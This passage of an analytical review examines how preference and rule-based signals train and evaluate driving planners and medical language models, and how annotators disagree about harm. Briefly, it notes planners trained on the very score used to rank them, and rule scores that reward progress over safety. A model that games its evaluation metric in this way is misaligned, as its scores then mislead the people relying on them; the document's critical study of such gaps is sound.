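The floor of 4 also hides the worst failures, since even a crash can score no lower. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a planner turned right where every rated trajectory turned left, and it received a 4. A planner that drove fast through the gap between two rated manoeuvres, a trajectory nobody had rated, also received a 4.

In late 2026, the best published result on the hidden test set seems to be 8.135. Seo and Joa (2026) obtained it in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* by adjusting how strongly an existing model's written reasoning steers its trajectory. The best earlier published score was 8.079, and *SWIFT* (2026), which appeared shortly afterwards, reports 8.005. The leading method described by Xu and colleagues in 2025 scored 7.986, about 0.15 points below Seo and Joa's result.

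An average score of 8.135 does not show how often a planner fails. A planner could reach it by scoring about 8 everywhere, or by scoring 10 in 69% of scenes and the minimum of 4 in the other 31%. Even if someone checked all 1,505 test segments and found no dangerous trajectory, the 3/n bound would rule out only failure rates above 0.2% in scenes of this kind.

Developers can also train on the score. Poutine, the 2025 leader, used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. AutoVLA, a similar model, used displacement error instead and scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning to its reward. That is plausible, but the two models also differed in their training data and in how they learned to write out their reasoning. Training a planner on the measure later used to rank it also gives it an advantage that may not carry over to real driving.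 Waymo has released ratings for only 479 segments, which is a small set for learning judgement.

### Training on driving style

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, a method meant to make planners match the style a driver likes. The team, which includes engineers from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, started from moments when a human driver had taken over from the automated system. They sorted these takeovers into six classes, such as "too conservative", and used them to find situations in which style matters. The team then used rules to mark the key frames, and people spot-checked them. This produced 4,489 clips of what the team calls aggressive driving, such as using the opposite lane to overtake.

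For each training scene, the planner generates eight trajectories. Each trajectory's reward is its closeness to the path the aggressive human driver took, and training makes trajectories with above-average rewards more likely. An additional term keeps the planner close to its earlier behaviour. Although the paper's title mentions "human feedback", the reward is the usual distance measure applied to drivers of a chosen style, and people compare pairs of trajectories only after training.

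Li and colleagues concede that distance doesn't show whether a trajectory overtakes, so they had people evaluate the results. Five professional annotators looked at 199 clips, chosen because the original planner strayed far from the desired style. Without knowing which model had produced which trajectory, the annotators picked the one that better fitted the requested style or called a tie. They judged the tuned planner better or equal in 75.2% of cases, against 65.3% for one that had only learned to imitate the aggressive clips. The 75.2% includes ties, so the tuned planner won outright less often than that.

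Nobody asked the annotators which trajectory was safer. Li and colleagues state that their method maintains safety constraints, and they report a score of 94.0 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks for collisions and road departures. But that score is for a planner that was not trained on any of the Li Auto data. For the style-tuned planner, they report distances, variety and the annotators' votes, but not how often it collided or left the road. Its average distance from human paths in ordinary driving fell from 1.04 to 0.91, but this is weak evidence of safety for the reasons already given.

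In one of the team's own examples, the original planner stays behind a group of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians or cyclists. The tuned planner moves into the opposite lane to pass them, with an oncoming vehicle in the scene. An annotator looking for an aggressive style would rightly prefer the new trajectory, but that preference is not evidence that the gap was big enough to pass safely.

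### Building pairs from safety rules

Shang and colleagues took the opposite approach and derived their pairs from NAVSIM's rules. The benchmark replays recorded scenes and scores each trajectory with the formula

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable road. EP measures progress, TTC the time left before a possible collision, and C comfort. All five run from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply the combined score by 100. A trajectory with 0.8 for progress and 1 on every other measure scores 92. If it leaves the road, it scores 0 regardless of progress or comfort. Under Waymo's deductions, a single safety violation lowers the score by 2 points out of 10.

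The planner first learns from a blend of two signals, closeness to the human path and the rule score, with ten times the weight on the rule score. DPO follows. The team samples 1,024 trajectories from the planner for each scene and takes the one with the highest blended score as the preferred one. A naive method would reject the one with the lowest score, but that trajectory is usually so bad that the planner learns little from the comparison. Shang and colleagues instead reject

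$$a_l=\arg\min_{a_i}\lVert a_i-\hat a\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{PDMS}(a_i)<0.3$$

where $\hat a$ is the human path and the rule score runs from 0 to 1. In words, they discard every trajectory that scores 0.3 or more and reject the remaining one that lies closest to the human's. It looks like good driving but clips a kerb or another car, which is exactly the mistake that imitation fails to penalise. They also tried rejecting the unsafe trajectory closest to the preferred one.

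| Training | No at-fault collision | On the road | Progress | Time to collision | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both, without DPO | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| DPO, naive pairs | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| DPO, unsafe and near the preferred path | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
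| DPO, unsafe and near the human path | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

Training on the careful, near-human pairs gave a score 0.7 points higher than training on naive ones. Shang and colleagues' text gives 1.2, but that is the gain over using no DPO. Naive pairs alone produced nearly all of the improvement in collisions. The near-human pairs mostly added better road-keeping, raising that score from 97.5 to 98.1. This makes sense, since a path that runs just over the edge of the road can lie very close to a human's.

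Among the planners trained without DPO, the one that learned from rules alone had a worse collision score than the one that only imitated people, and the worst in the table. Shang and colleagues say it drove aggressively. Rules greatly improved road-keeping, but human paths seem to have added a caution around other vehicles that the planner did not learn from the rule score alone.

For safety-critical use, the remaining failures matter more than the gains. NAVSIM's test set has about 12,000 cases, each covering four seconds. A collision score of 98.5 corresponds to roughly 180 cases with an at-fault collision, and a road score of 98.1 to about 230 where the car leaves the road. The recorded human drivers score 100 on both. NAVSIM favours challenging scenes, so these are not rates for everyday driving, but they are far from the standard a carmaker would need.

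Other vehicles in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does, so Shang and colleagues also ran their planner in Bench2Drive, a simulator in which its decisions affect what happens next. It completed 30.6% of 220 routes without a violation, barely ahead of an older planner's 30.0%, and its ride was less comfortable than that of two other planners. They did not report Bench2Drive results for a version without DPO, so it is unclear whether the preference pairs helped there. Later papers report higher scores. *AgentMoT* (2026) reports a success rate of 85% on the same routes. On NAVSIM, *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 90.5 with the same image network that Shang and colleagues used.

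### Feasibility first, and preferences without pairs

A rule can also decide which comparisons count. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to generate dangerous traffic for testing self-driving software. The model controls another vehicle and is trained to make the car under test crash while still driving as a real person might. If the training reward adds up danger, realism and compliance with the map, a very dangerous trajectory that passes through a building can outscore a legal one.

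Their solution, hierarchical preference optimisation, builds pairs in two tiers. Any trajectory that respects the map beats any that doesn't. Between two that do, the one with the better balance of danger and realism wins if the difference exceeds a set margin. The team then applies the DPO loss to all pairs. A computer calculates the preferences in both tiers, so these are not human choices either.

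With this ordering, nearly 90% of the generated trajectories respected the map. A weighted penalty for violations did less well, and without any map term the model learned to take off-road shortcuts. The result supports ranking a hard requirement above a preference, but training on pairs didn't fully enforce the requirement. About one trajectory in ten still broke the map rule, even though that rule had decided every comparison where the two trajectories differed on it, because DPO makes the losing trajectories less likely but doesn't forbid them. Constrained training of language models likewise treats safety as a separate requirement.

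Nie and colleagues then used the generated traffic to train driving software in simulation. In tests on scenarios from the same generator, this software crashed in 31% of cases, compared with 44% for software trained only on replayed traffic. The benefit extended to scenarios from a rival generator, CAT, where the figures were 31% and 45%. Software trained on CAT's scenarios did slightly better there, crashing in 30% of cases.

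In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) train a planner without pairs. They argue that pairs waste data because using one winner and one loser leaves out all the other candidates. They keep the quarter of candidates closest to the human path and rank them by the sum of the logarithms of their rule scores. A near-zero score for collision avoidance or road-keeping greatly lowers this sum, whatever the other scores are. Trajectories above an upper threshold count as desirable, those below a lower threshold count as undesirable, and those in between supply a reference point. Training then raises the probability of each desirable trajectory and lowers that of each undesirable one, both relative to that point.

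Together with direct training on the combined score, this raised the NAVSIM result from 88.3 to 89.6. Chen and colleagues did not report results for direct training alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the preferences. They also did not run a pairwise version of the same planner, so their argument against pairs is untested. They used only the non-reactive benchmark and proposed future tests in which other vehicles respond.

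### What people add and what rules add

Rules work well for checking things that someone can define and measure. A simulator can test thousands of trajectories per scene for collisions and road departures, more than any panel of raters could, and give a reason for each failure.

But a rule covers only the situations its writers anticipated. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds on the road, which a collision check can't account for because the birds aren't annotated as objects. They also note that a car may reasonably drive partly off the road to avoid an accident. NAVSIM's formula would give that trajectory a zero, while a human rater could give it a 10. *DriveCritic* (2025) similarly criticizes a newer version of the formula for lacking awareness of context.

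Once planners become good, a rule-based score can also reward them for covering more ground rather than for driving more safely. *DriveZero* (2026) reports what may be the first planner of its kind to beat the human drivers on NAVSIM. The humans have perfect marks for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and lose points almost entirely for progress, so a planner can only outscore them by making more progress. The DriveZero planner with the most training data scores 92.5 for progress, against the humans' 87.5.

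People can supply what such formulas leave out, including comfort, style and judgement in scenes that no rule anticipated. There is still little evidence that planners learn these things from people. Li and colleagues' annotators judged only style, and Waymo's ratings cover few scenes. None of the papers by Li, Shang, Nie, Chen and their respective colleagues used people's choices between two trajectories for training. Such choices are used mainly for evaluation. *DriveJudge* (2026), for example, checks driving metrics against 862 pairwise preferences, but GPT-4 made the choices and humans verified them.

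All of these results come from recordings or simulators, not from cars on public roads. Recordings are the weaker test because a planner may do well on them without reacting to the traffic. The planner in *Driving on Memory* (2026) came close to the best camera-based models on NAVSIM without any camera images of the current scene. It used images from earlier drives past the same place, along with the car's own initial motion. Simulators are more demanding when the planner's actions affect what happens next. In one such simulator, built from real drives, Seo and Joa's method passed 262 of 300 ten-second scenes and had 7 at-fault collisions, compared with 252 and 13 for the unmodified model. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the method still caused a collision in about one scene out of 43.

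## What doctors prefer and what they rate as safe

Engineers built most of the preference pairs in the radiology and driving studies from rules, automatic scores or edited text, so those pairs are weak evidence of how experts choose. MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians judge medical answers written by language models, records real choices. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 of them, made by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The same clinicians also rated the answers for safety, so the two judgements can be compared directly. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. Their data support this for rankings of models, with some reservations, but much less for individual choices. They evaluated existing models and trained none, so any conclusion about training drawn from these choices is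 an inference.

### Choices and ratings from the same clinicians

On MOOVE, a clinician reads a question or a short patient case, sees two answers without the models' names, and picks the better one. The clinician also rates each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (factual correctness and agreement with current guidelines). A rating of −2 marks a severe failure, such as dangerous advice, and −1 marks a notable problem, such as an answer that could mislead or that omits a key constraint. Elhassan and colleagues count both ratings as failures.

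For each criterion $k$, they subtract the rejected answer's rating from the chosen answer's:

$$\Delta_k=s_k(\text{chosen})-s_k(\text{rejected})$$

The "safety contradiction rate" is the share of votes with $\Delta_k<0$, where the clinician chose the answer they had rated lower. The "safety non-informativeness rate" also includes ties, so it is the share with $\Delta_k\le 0$. The team computed both rates on the 5,168 votes, about a fifth of the total, that had complete data for both answers.

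| Criterion | Votes | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equal | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When clinicians' harmlessness ratings for two answers differed, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time. When their accuracy ratings differed, they chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues stress that the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of votes and no better on accuracy in 39.0%, and they describe such votes as carrying no positive safety signal. But most of the votes in the harmlessness group were ties, which made up 42.0% of all votes. Ties are common on a five-point scale, and a clinician who finds two answers equally harmless has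 to choose between them for some other reason.

These percentages may overstate how well clinicians' preferences match their judgments of safety. The same person voted and rated, and someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything, including safety. The published rates also don't separate ties between two good answers from ties between two bad ones, where even the chosen answer is unsafe.

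If a developer trained a model on these votes, about 54% of the pairs would favour the less harmful answer and 4% the more harmful one, a ratio of more than 13 to 1. The model would learn from the other 42% to favour whatever else had decided the choice.

### What predicts a choice

To find out what decided the votes, the team fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of a choice from the differences between two answers. One regression used the harmlessness and accuracy ratings. Another used what Elhassan and colleagues call surface features, namely an answer's length and the clinicians' ratings of its clarity and completeness. A third used refusals and advice to seek further care, which software detected from the wording. The measure of fit is McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

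$$R^2=1-\frac{\ell(\hat\beta)}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell(\hat\beta)$ is the sum of the log probabilities that the regression gave to the clinicians' actual choices, and $\ell_0$ is the same sum for a model that gives every choice 50%. An $R^2$ of 0 means the regression predicts no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The typical probability it gave to the actual choice (a geometric mean) is $0.5^{\,1-R^2}$.

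| Features | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and advice to seek care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Harmlessness and accuracy | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues convert the separate values into shares, 51.6% for surface features and 48.3% for safety, and conclude that surface features outweigh safety. The difference is slight, and the shares ignore overlap. The two values add up to 1.139, but the regression with all the features reaches only 0.731, so roughly 0.41 of the fit is common to both groups. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the fit by 0.18, and doing the reverse raises it by 0.14. Accuracy, clarity and completeness tend to occur together in good answers, and the regressions can't show which of them the clinicians responded to. The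 comparison also slightly favours the surface group, because it has three features against two and the safety group leaves out the ratings for reasoning and handling of uncertainty.

The surface share was higher within specialties, at 57.8% in surgery and 66.4% in urology. Elhassan and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise doesn't keep doctors from being swayed by fluent writing, but these shares have the same overlap problem.

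The value of 0.0002 is weak evidence that clinicians don't penalize cautious answers, because the software found refusals and advice to seek further care in well under a tenth of answers. A feature that rarely differs between two answers can't explain many votes, even if it decides the vote when it appears.

### Length and completeness

Winning answers on MOOVE were systematically longer than losing ones, which Elhassan and colleagues call a verbosity bias. The same tendency appears in *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians who put their own questions to pairs of models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others.

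Length may not be the cause, however. When the MedArena team added formatting to a Bradley–Terry model, length no longer had a clear effect, but bold text did. Its coefficient was 0.63, so a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text would raise an answer's chance of winning an even match to 65%. Bold text may help a busy doctor find the dose, but it doesn't make the dose correct, so a preference for it is better evidence of a surface bias than a preference for length is. The clinicians gave a written reason for only 153 votes. About a third of those reasons mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Nobody checked the answers for correctness, and the team warns that persuasive but wrong answers may have won too often.

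Length is also hard to separate from the model that wrote the answer. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), raters compared a new clinical model with three others and preferred the longer answer in 98.7% of 158 clear verdicts on spine cases. The new model's answers listed clinical content more exhaustively than the others, so the raters may have liked the content. On obesity cases, raters preferred the longer answer in only 37% of 54 clear verdicts between the new model and GPT-5.

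Treating completeness as a surface feature is the weakest step in Elhassan and colleagues' argument. On their own scale, omitting a key constraint is a notable problem. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found that omissions were the main danger in AI advice. They studied 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, across 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Three physicians rated each action for the harm of taking it or of leaving it out. Software then checked which actions each model recommended. The worst of the main models made potentially severe errors in 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors across models.

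A doctor who prefers the more complete of two answers may therefore be choosing the safer one. The NOHARM figures probably overstate how often this happens, because the software was strict about actions that an answer implied but didn't state, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Still, a regression that classes completeness as a "surface" feature wrongly attributes some of the safety signal to surface features.

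A long answer can also contain more mistakes. Elhassan and colleagues report harmlessness failures in 49.7% of ratings for long answers and 22.6% for short ones. When they split the data by case length instead, the rates are 36.9% for long cases and 22.0% for short ones. These numbers don't fit the rest of the paper, in which no model has an overall harmlessness failure rate above 18.0%. The rates for advice to seek further care are also inconsistent, since they are below 1.5% in both halves of one split and above 5% in both halves of the other. Even if the figures were sound, they wouldn't show that length causes failures, because hard cases tend to get long answers.

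### Rankings and failure rates

Elhassan and colleagues also used the votes to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. They mention 13 models, but their results table lists 12, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. If the preferred models were also safer, lower-ranked models would have higher failure rates.

| Rank | Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on ECG images |
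|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | no |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | no |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | no |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | no |
| 5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | yes |
| 6 | Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | yes |
| 7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | yes |
| 8 | MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | no |
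| 9 | Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | yes |
| 10 | Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | no |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | no |
| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | yes |

A figure in the paper gives a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference rank and harmlessness failures. Rank correlations run from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. Since rank 1 is the most preferred, this value would mean that clinicians tend to prefer the more harmful models. The table above does not support that conclusion. The correlation calculated from the table is 0.06 for harmlessness and 0.08 for accuracy, which amounts to no relation. Leaving out GPT-OSS raises the harmlessness value to 0.38, so the most preferred models then fail somewhat less often. Among the seven models that were never given an ECG image, the harmlessness value is −0.21. With so few models,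 none of these values differs reliably from zero, and a moderate relation in either direction could go undetected.

The table also doesn't fully support some claims in the paper's text. Elhassan and colleagues write that some of the most preferred models have negative average ratings on both criteria, but every model in the table has a positive average for harmlessness, and only Qwen-VL Max, in ninth place, has a negative average for accuracy. They also contrast the leader's harmlessness failure rate of 18.0% with the 7.2% of "a more conservative model", but that model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came second.

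The top two models' scores differ by only 0.09, which predicts that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS in 52% of direct comparisons. Yet their rated failure rates differ by a factor of 2.5. Neither model was tested on images, so the ECGs can't explain this gap, although the two may have been tested on different text cases.

The main reason for caution about the whole table is that the models were tested on different cases. Clinicians in different specialties chose which models to test, and the models that can read images received harder material. A hard case raises a model's failure rate but doesn't lower its preference score in the same way, because a vote compares two answers to the same case. A model that fails on 40% of ECGs, against rivals that fail on 60%, would win most of its votes and still look less safe than a mediocre model that answered only easy questions. Rankings by preference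 and by failure rate could therefore differ even if clinicians always voted for the safer answer.

Failure rates differed widely between specialties. Clinicians found a failure on harmlessness or accuracy in 89.9% of 1,226 answers about ECGs and 38.2% of 1,360 answers in pathology, but in only 3.6% of 2,084 answers in reproductive health. They found none in general surgery, but with only 41 answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. The exact ECG figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports failure rates of 35% to 53% for the five models tested on ECGs.

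Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. They reverse a clinician's vote if the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. Several models change places, and the team says that the more conservative ones tend to rise. Based on the contradiction rates above, the rule reverses at most 6.1% of votes, so the changes in order suggest that many of the models had similar scores before the adjustment.

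The rule has two weaknesses. It reverses a vote when the two criteria conflict, so an accurate answer rated slightly less harmless can lose to an inaccurate one. It also leaves every tie unchanged, including ties between two dangerous answers. Elhassan and colleagues' more useful recommendation is to publish failure rates on safety criteria for each specialty. The problems with their correlation and surface shares don't weaken the evidence for this, because votes don't measure failure rates and four in ten votes don't distinguish the answers on harmlessness. Some teams go further and train models on criteria physicians wrote.

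### Errors counted separately from preference

If a clinician on MOOVE misses an error, both the vote and the rating will be wrong, and the two will agree. Counting errors separately is a stronger check. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) describes a study of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Twenty-two physicians compared a doctor's summary with a language model's, without knowing which was which. Reviewers also checked both summaries for errors against the notes from the stay.

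The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the doctors' 1.82, yet the reviewing doctors showed no significant preference for either. They found the model's summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, so they did not simply favour the fuller text. The errors were mostly minor. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, the model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the doctors' 0.36, and only one summary, by the model, scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. Grave errors may still affect doctors' preferences even if minor ones hardly do, but this study had too few grave errors to test that.

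*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' preferences with measured accuracy for models trained in different ways. The study used more than 8,000 treatment records from a Chinese hospital. One model learned only to imitate the records. A second also received reinforcement learning, and its choices matched the recorded decisions slightly more often, at 77.1% against 76.7% on average. Doctors then reviewed 100 cases blind. They chose the imitation-only model's answer 51.2% of the time, the second model's 26.2%, and the plan that the patient's own doctors had recorded 22.7%.

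The team calls this an alignment paradox, but "accuracy" here means agreement with the recorded plans, which the reviewers chose least often. A model could therefore lose points by proposing a better plan. The second model was also slightly worse at choosing the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries and the starting dose, and the reviewers rated its plans as less feasible. They may have noticed real faults that were hidden by the average. The hallucination ratings fit the team's interpretation better. The reviewers found invented content in 18.6% of the preferred model's answers and 15.0% of the other's, though with 100 cases the difference could be due to chance.

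The same team also trained a version with DPO. Its treatment choices improved slightly, but the share of initial diagnoses that were at least partly right fell from 87.5% to 41.3%. The team suspects that noisy or ambiguous training data caused the drop. The result is a reason for caution about using DPO on clinical records, but it doesn't test learning from doctors' votes, because the reviewers made their choices after training.

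In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right alone and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (margin of error 51% to 78%). This figure doesn't carry over directly to preference votes, because the physicians weren't choosing between two answers. However, these physicians had already worked out the right answer, which annotators usually haven't done when they pick the better of two drafts, so annotators may be easier to sway.

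## Annotators who disagree about what is harmful

Many of the medical questions on MOOVE have an accepted answer, so a clinician who overlooks a dangerous dose has made a mistake. People also disagree about harm when nobody has made a mistake, for example over whether a joke is racist or a risk is worth taking. A reward model gives each output a single score, so training has to combine these judgements. It does so with what is in effect a voting rule, and the winner can depend on which answers the developers compared.

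### Safety ratings from 104 people

Most labelling tasks collect three to five judgements per item, which is too few to tell a minority view from a mistake. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the last reply in each of 350 conversations where people had tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into an unsafe reply. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. After they removed 19 raters for careless work, 104 raters and 36,400 judgements remained. A companion set covers 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people from the US and India.

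Each rater in the smaller set answered 16 questions, which covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe, so a rater who feared violence and one who objected to product promotion can reach the same verdict over quite different faults. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

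These annotators rated single replies instead of choosing between two, so the Bradley–Terry model cannot be fitted to their ratings directly. The ratings are still relevant to preference training, because picking the safer of two replies requires the same judgment about what is unsafe. The topics are mostly social, and only about 7% of the 350 conversations concerned medicine.

Google's own trust and safety specialists also labelled the 350 conversations. They disagreed with the raters' majority in 34% of cases: in 30% the specialist said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse. Random slips would mostly cancel out in a vote of 104 people, so the gap probably reflects different standards. The specialists write the rating guidelines and know the policies behind them. A model trained on the majority's verdicts would learn to accept replies that the specialists considered unsafe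 in about 105 conversations.

### Differences between groups

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed how the safety ratings varied with the raters' backgrounds. In their opening example, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. If a developer had asked three people at random from each group, a majority would have said unsafe 30% of the time with White raters and 78% of the time with Black raters.

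Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and it isn't typical. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap this wide in a handful of the 350 conversations. The team fitted a statistical model to the ratings from all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. The model gives each rater and conversation its own baseline and adds the effects of race, gender, age and education. Race had no clear effect by itself, but it did in combination with other characteristics. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either sex.

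Severity also affected the ratings. Among Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an unsafe verdict rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points among White raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so this estimate is uncertain. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. Older raters gave fewer safe ratings according to one passage, but younger raters were more likely to say unsafe according to the discussion.

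Developers can't easily correct for these differences by adding a few people from each group. The raters' recorded characteristics and the phase of data collection together accounted for less than a third of the variation in the ratings, and the largest differences were linked to the phase. Much of the rest came from the individual raters and conversations. A rater's race or age is therefore only a rough guide to how that person will judge a reply.

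### Comparisons from 75 countries

PRISM, the source of the example about South Africa's president, contains comparative judgements from a wider population. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, either on any topic, on their values, or on matters that people in their community disagree about. They rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see.

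Four such scores give a ranking and therefore six pairs, unless some are tied. Unlike a ranking, they also show how far apart the answers were. But people use sliders differently, so one person's 70 may express more approval than another's 85. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. They told the models to use at most 50 words per answer so that length would not sway the participants.

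Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had done on each quality and how much that quality had influenced their choice. The two ratings were strongly correlated for every quality except safety. This fits the evidence from MOOVE that a choice can be a weak sign of safety, although Kirk and colleagues caution that the task's design may have affected these ratings.

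The sample is broad but not representative of the world's population. All participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of models tuned to individual users, uses the same data and notes that few datasets link people's profiles to their preferences in this way.

### Telling error from disagreement

Suppose 70% of annotators call a reply safe and 30% call it unsafe. Everyone might consider it safe on careful reflection but mislabel it 30% of the time, or 30% might sincerely consider it unsafe and nobody has made a mistake. Both explanations produce the same totals, so collecting votes from more people measures the split more precisely but doesn't show which explanation is right.

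Asking the same people again distinguishes slips from sincere disagreement. If the split comes from slips, a person gives the same answer twice with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2$, or 58%. If it comes from sincere disagreement, everyone repeats their first answer. Real data will fall between the two. The second question has to come late enough that people have forgotten their first answer. It also needs to be mixed with items that have an obvious answer, to identify raters who are perfectly consistent only because they click "safe" every time. Thirteen people took part in both rounds of rating for the 990 DICES conversations, and their answers may provide a little evidence of this kind.

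Ratings from many people offer a weaker test. Mistakes should be scattered, while sincere disagreement tends to recur among the same people on the same kind of content. But a few ratings per item won't reveal this pattern. If 60% of the population considers a reply unsafe, most members of a five-person panel will consider it safe 32% of the time. According to Smith's report on a 2023 talk by Aroyo, reducing the number of DICES raters to between 20 and 50 gave an ambiguity level of 23% to 35%, and reducing it below 20 gave around 40% or more.

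Researchers look for signs of carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues removed people who worked suspiciously fast (the median was 120 seconds per conversation) or who gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, then checked their answers by hand. That criterion risks catching conscientious people with minority views. Aroyo and colleagues concede that separating sincere beliefs from error needs more work.

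Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that developers can avoid some disagreement by training annotators, giving them clear instructions and practice items, keeping sessions short and running a pilot to find confusing questions. They distinguish tasks by how much judgement they require. If two people count the words in a document and get different numbers, at least one has made an error, but people judging whether a remark is sexist draw on their own experience, and Kraus and Kroll would keep their disagreement in the data. On this view, checking a drug dose against a guideline is close to counting words, while deciding how much risk a patient should accept requires more judgement.

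They also warn against using very detailed rules to force annotators to agree. In a case they cite, researchers classified violence on television so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders agreed on classifications that few viewers would have accepted.

Their own case study shows how much disagreement can remain after training. They gave 80 people a worked example and a practice question, then had them judge whether questions from PRISM called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The 50 questions were hard ones on which two automatic filters had disagreed. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped. A hospital that hires annotators should still follow the advice, but the evidence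 here does not suggest that training will remove most disagreement about values.

### What a single reward model does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, the instructions that person received or a passing distraction. They proved that if developers compare all pairs of answers equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers by their Borda count, named after a voting system. For an answer $a$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$, this is

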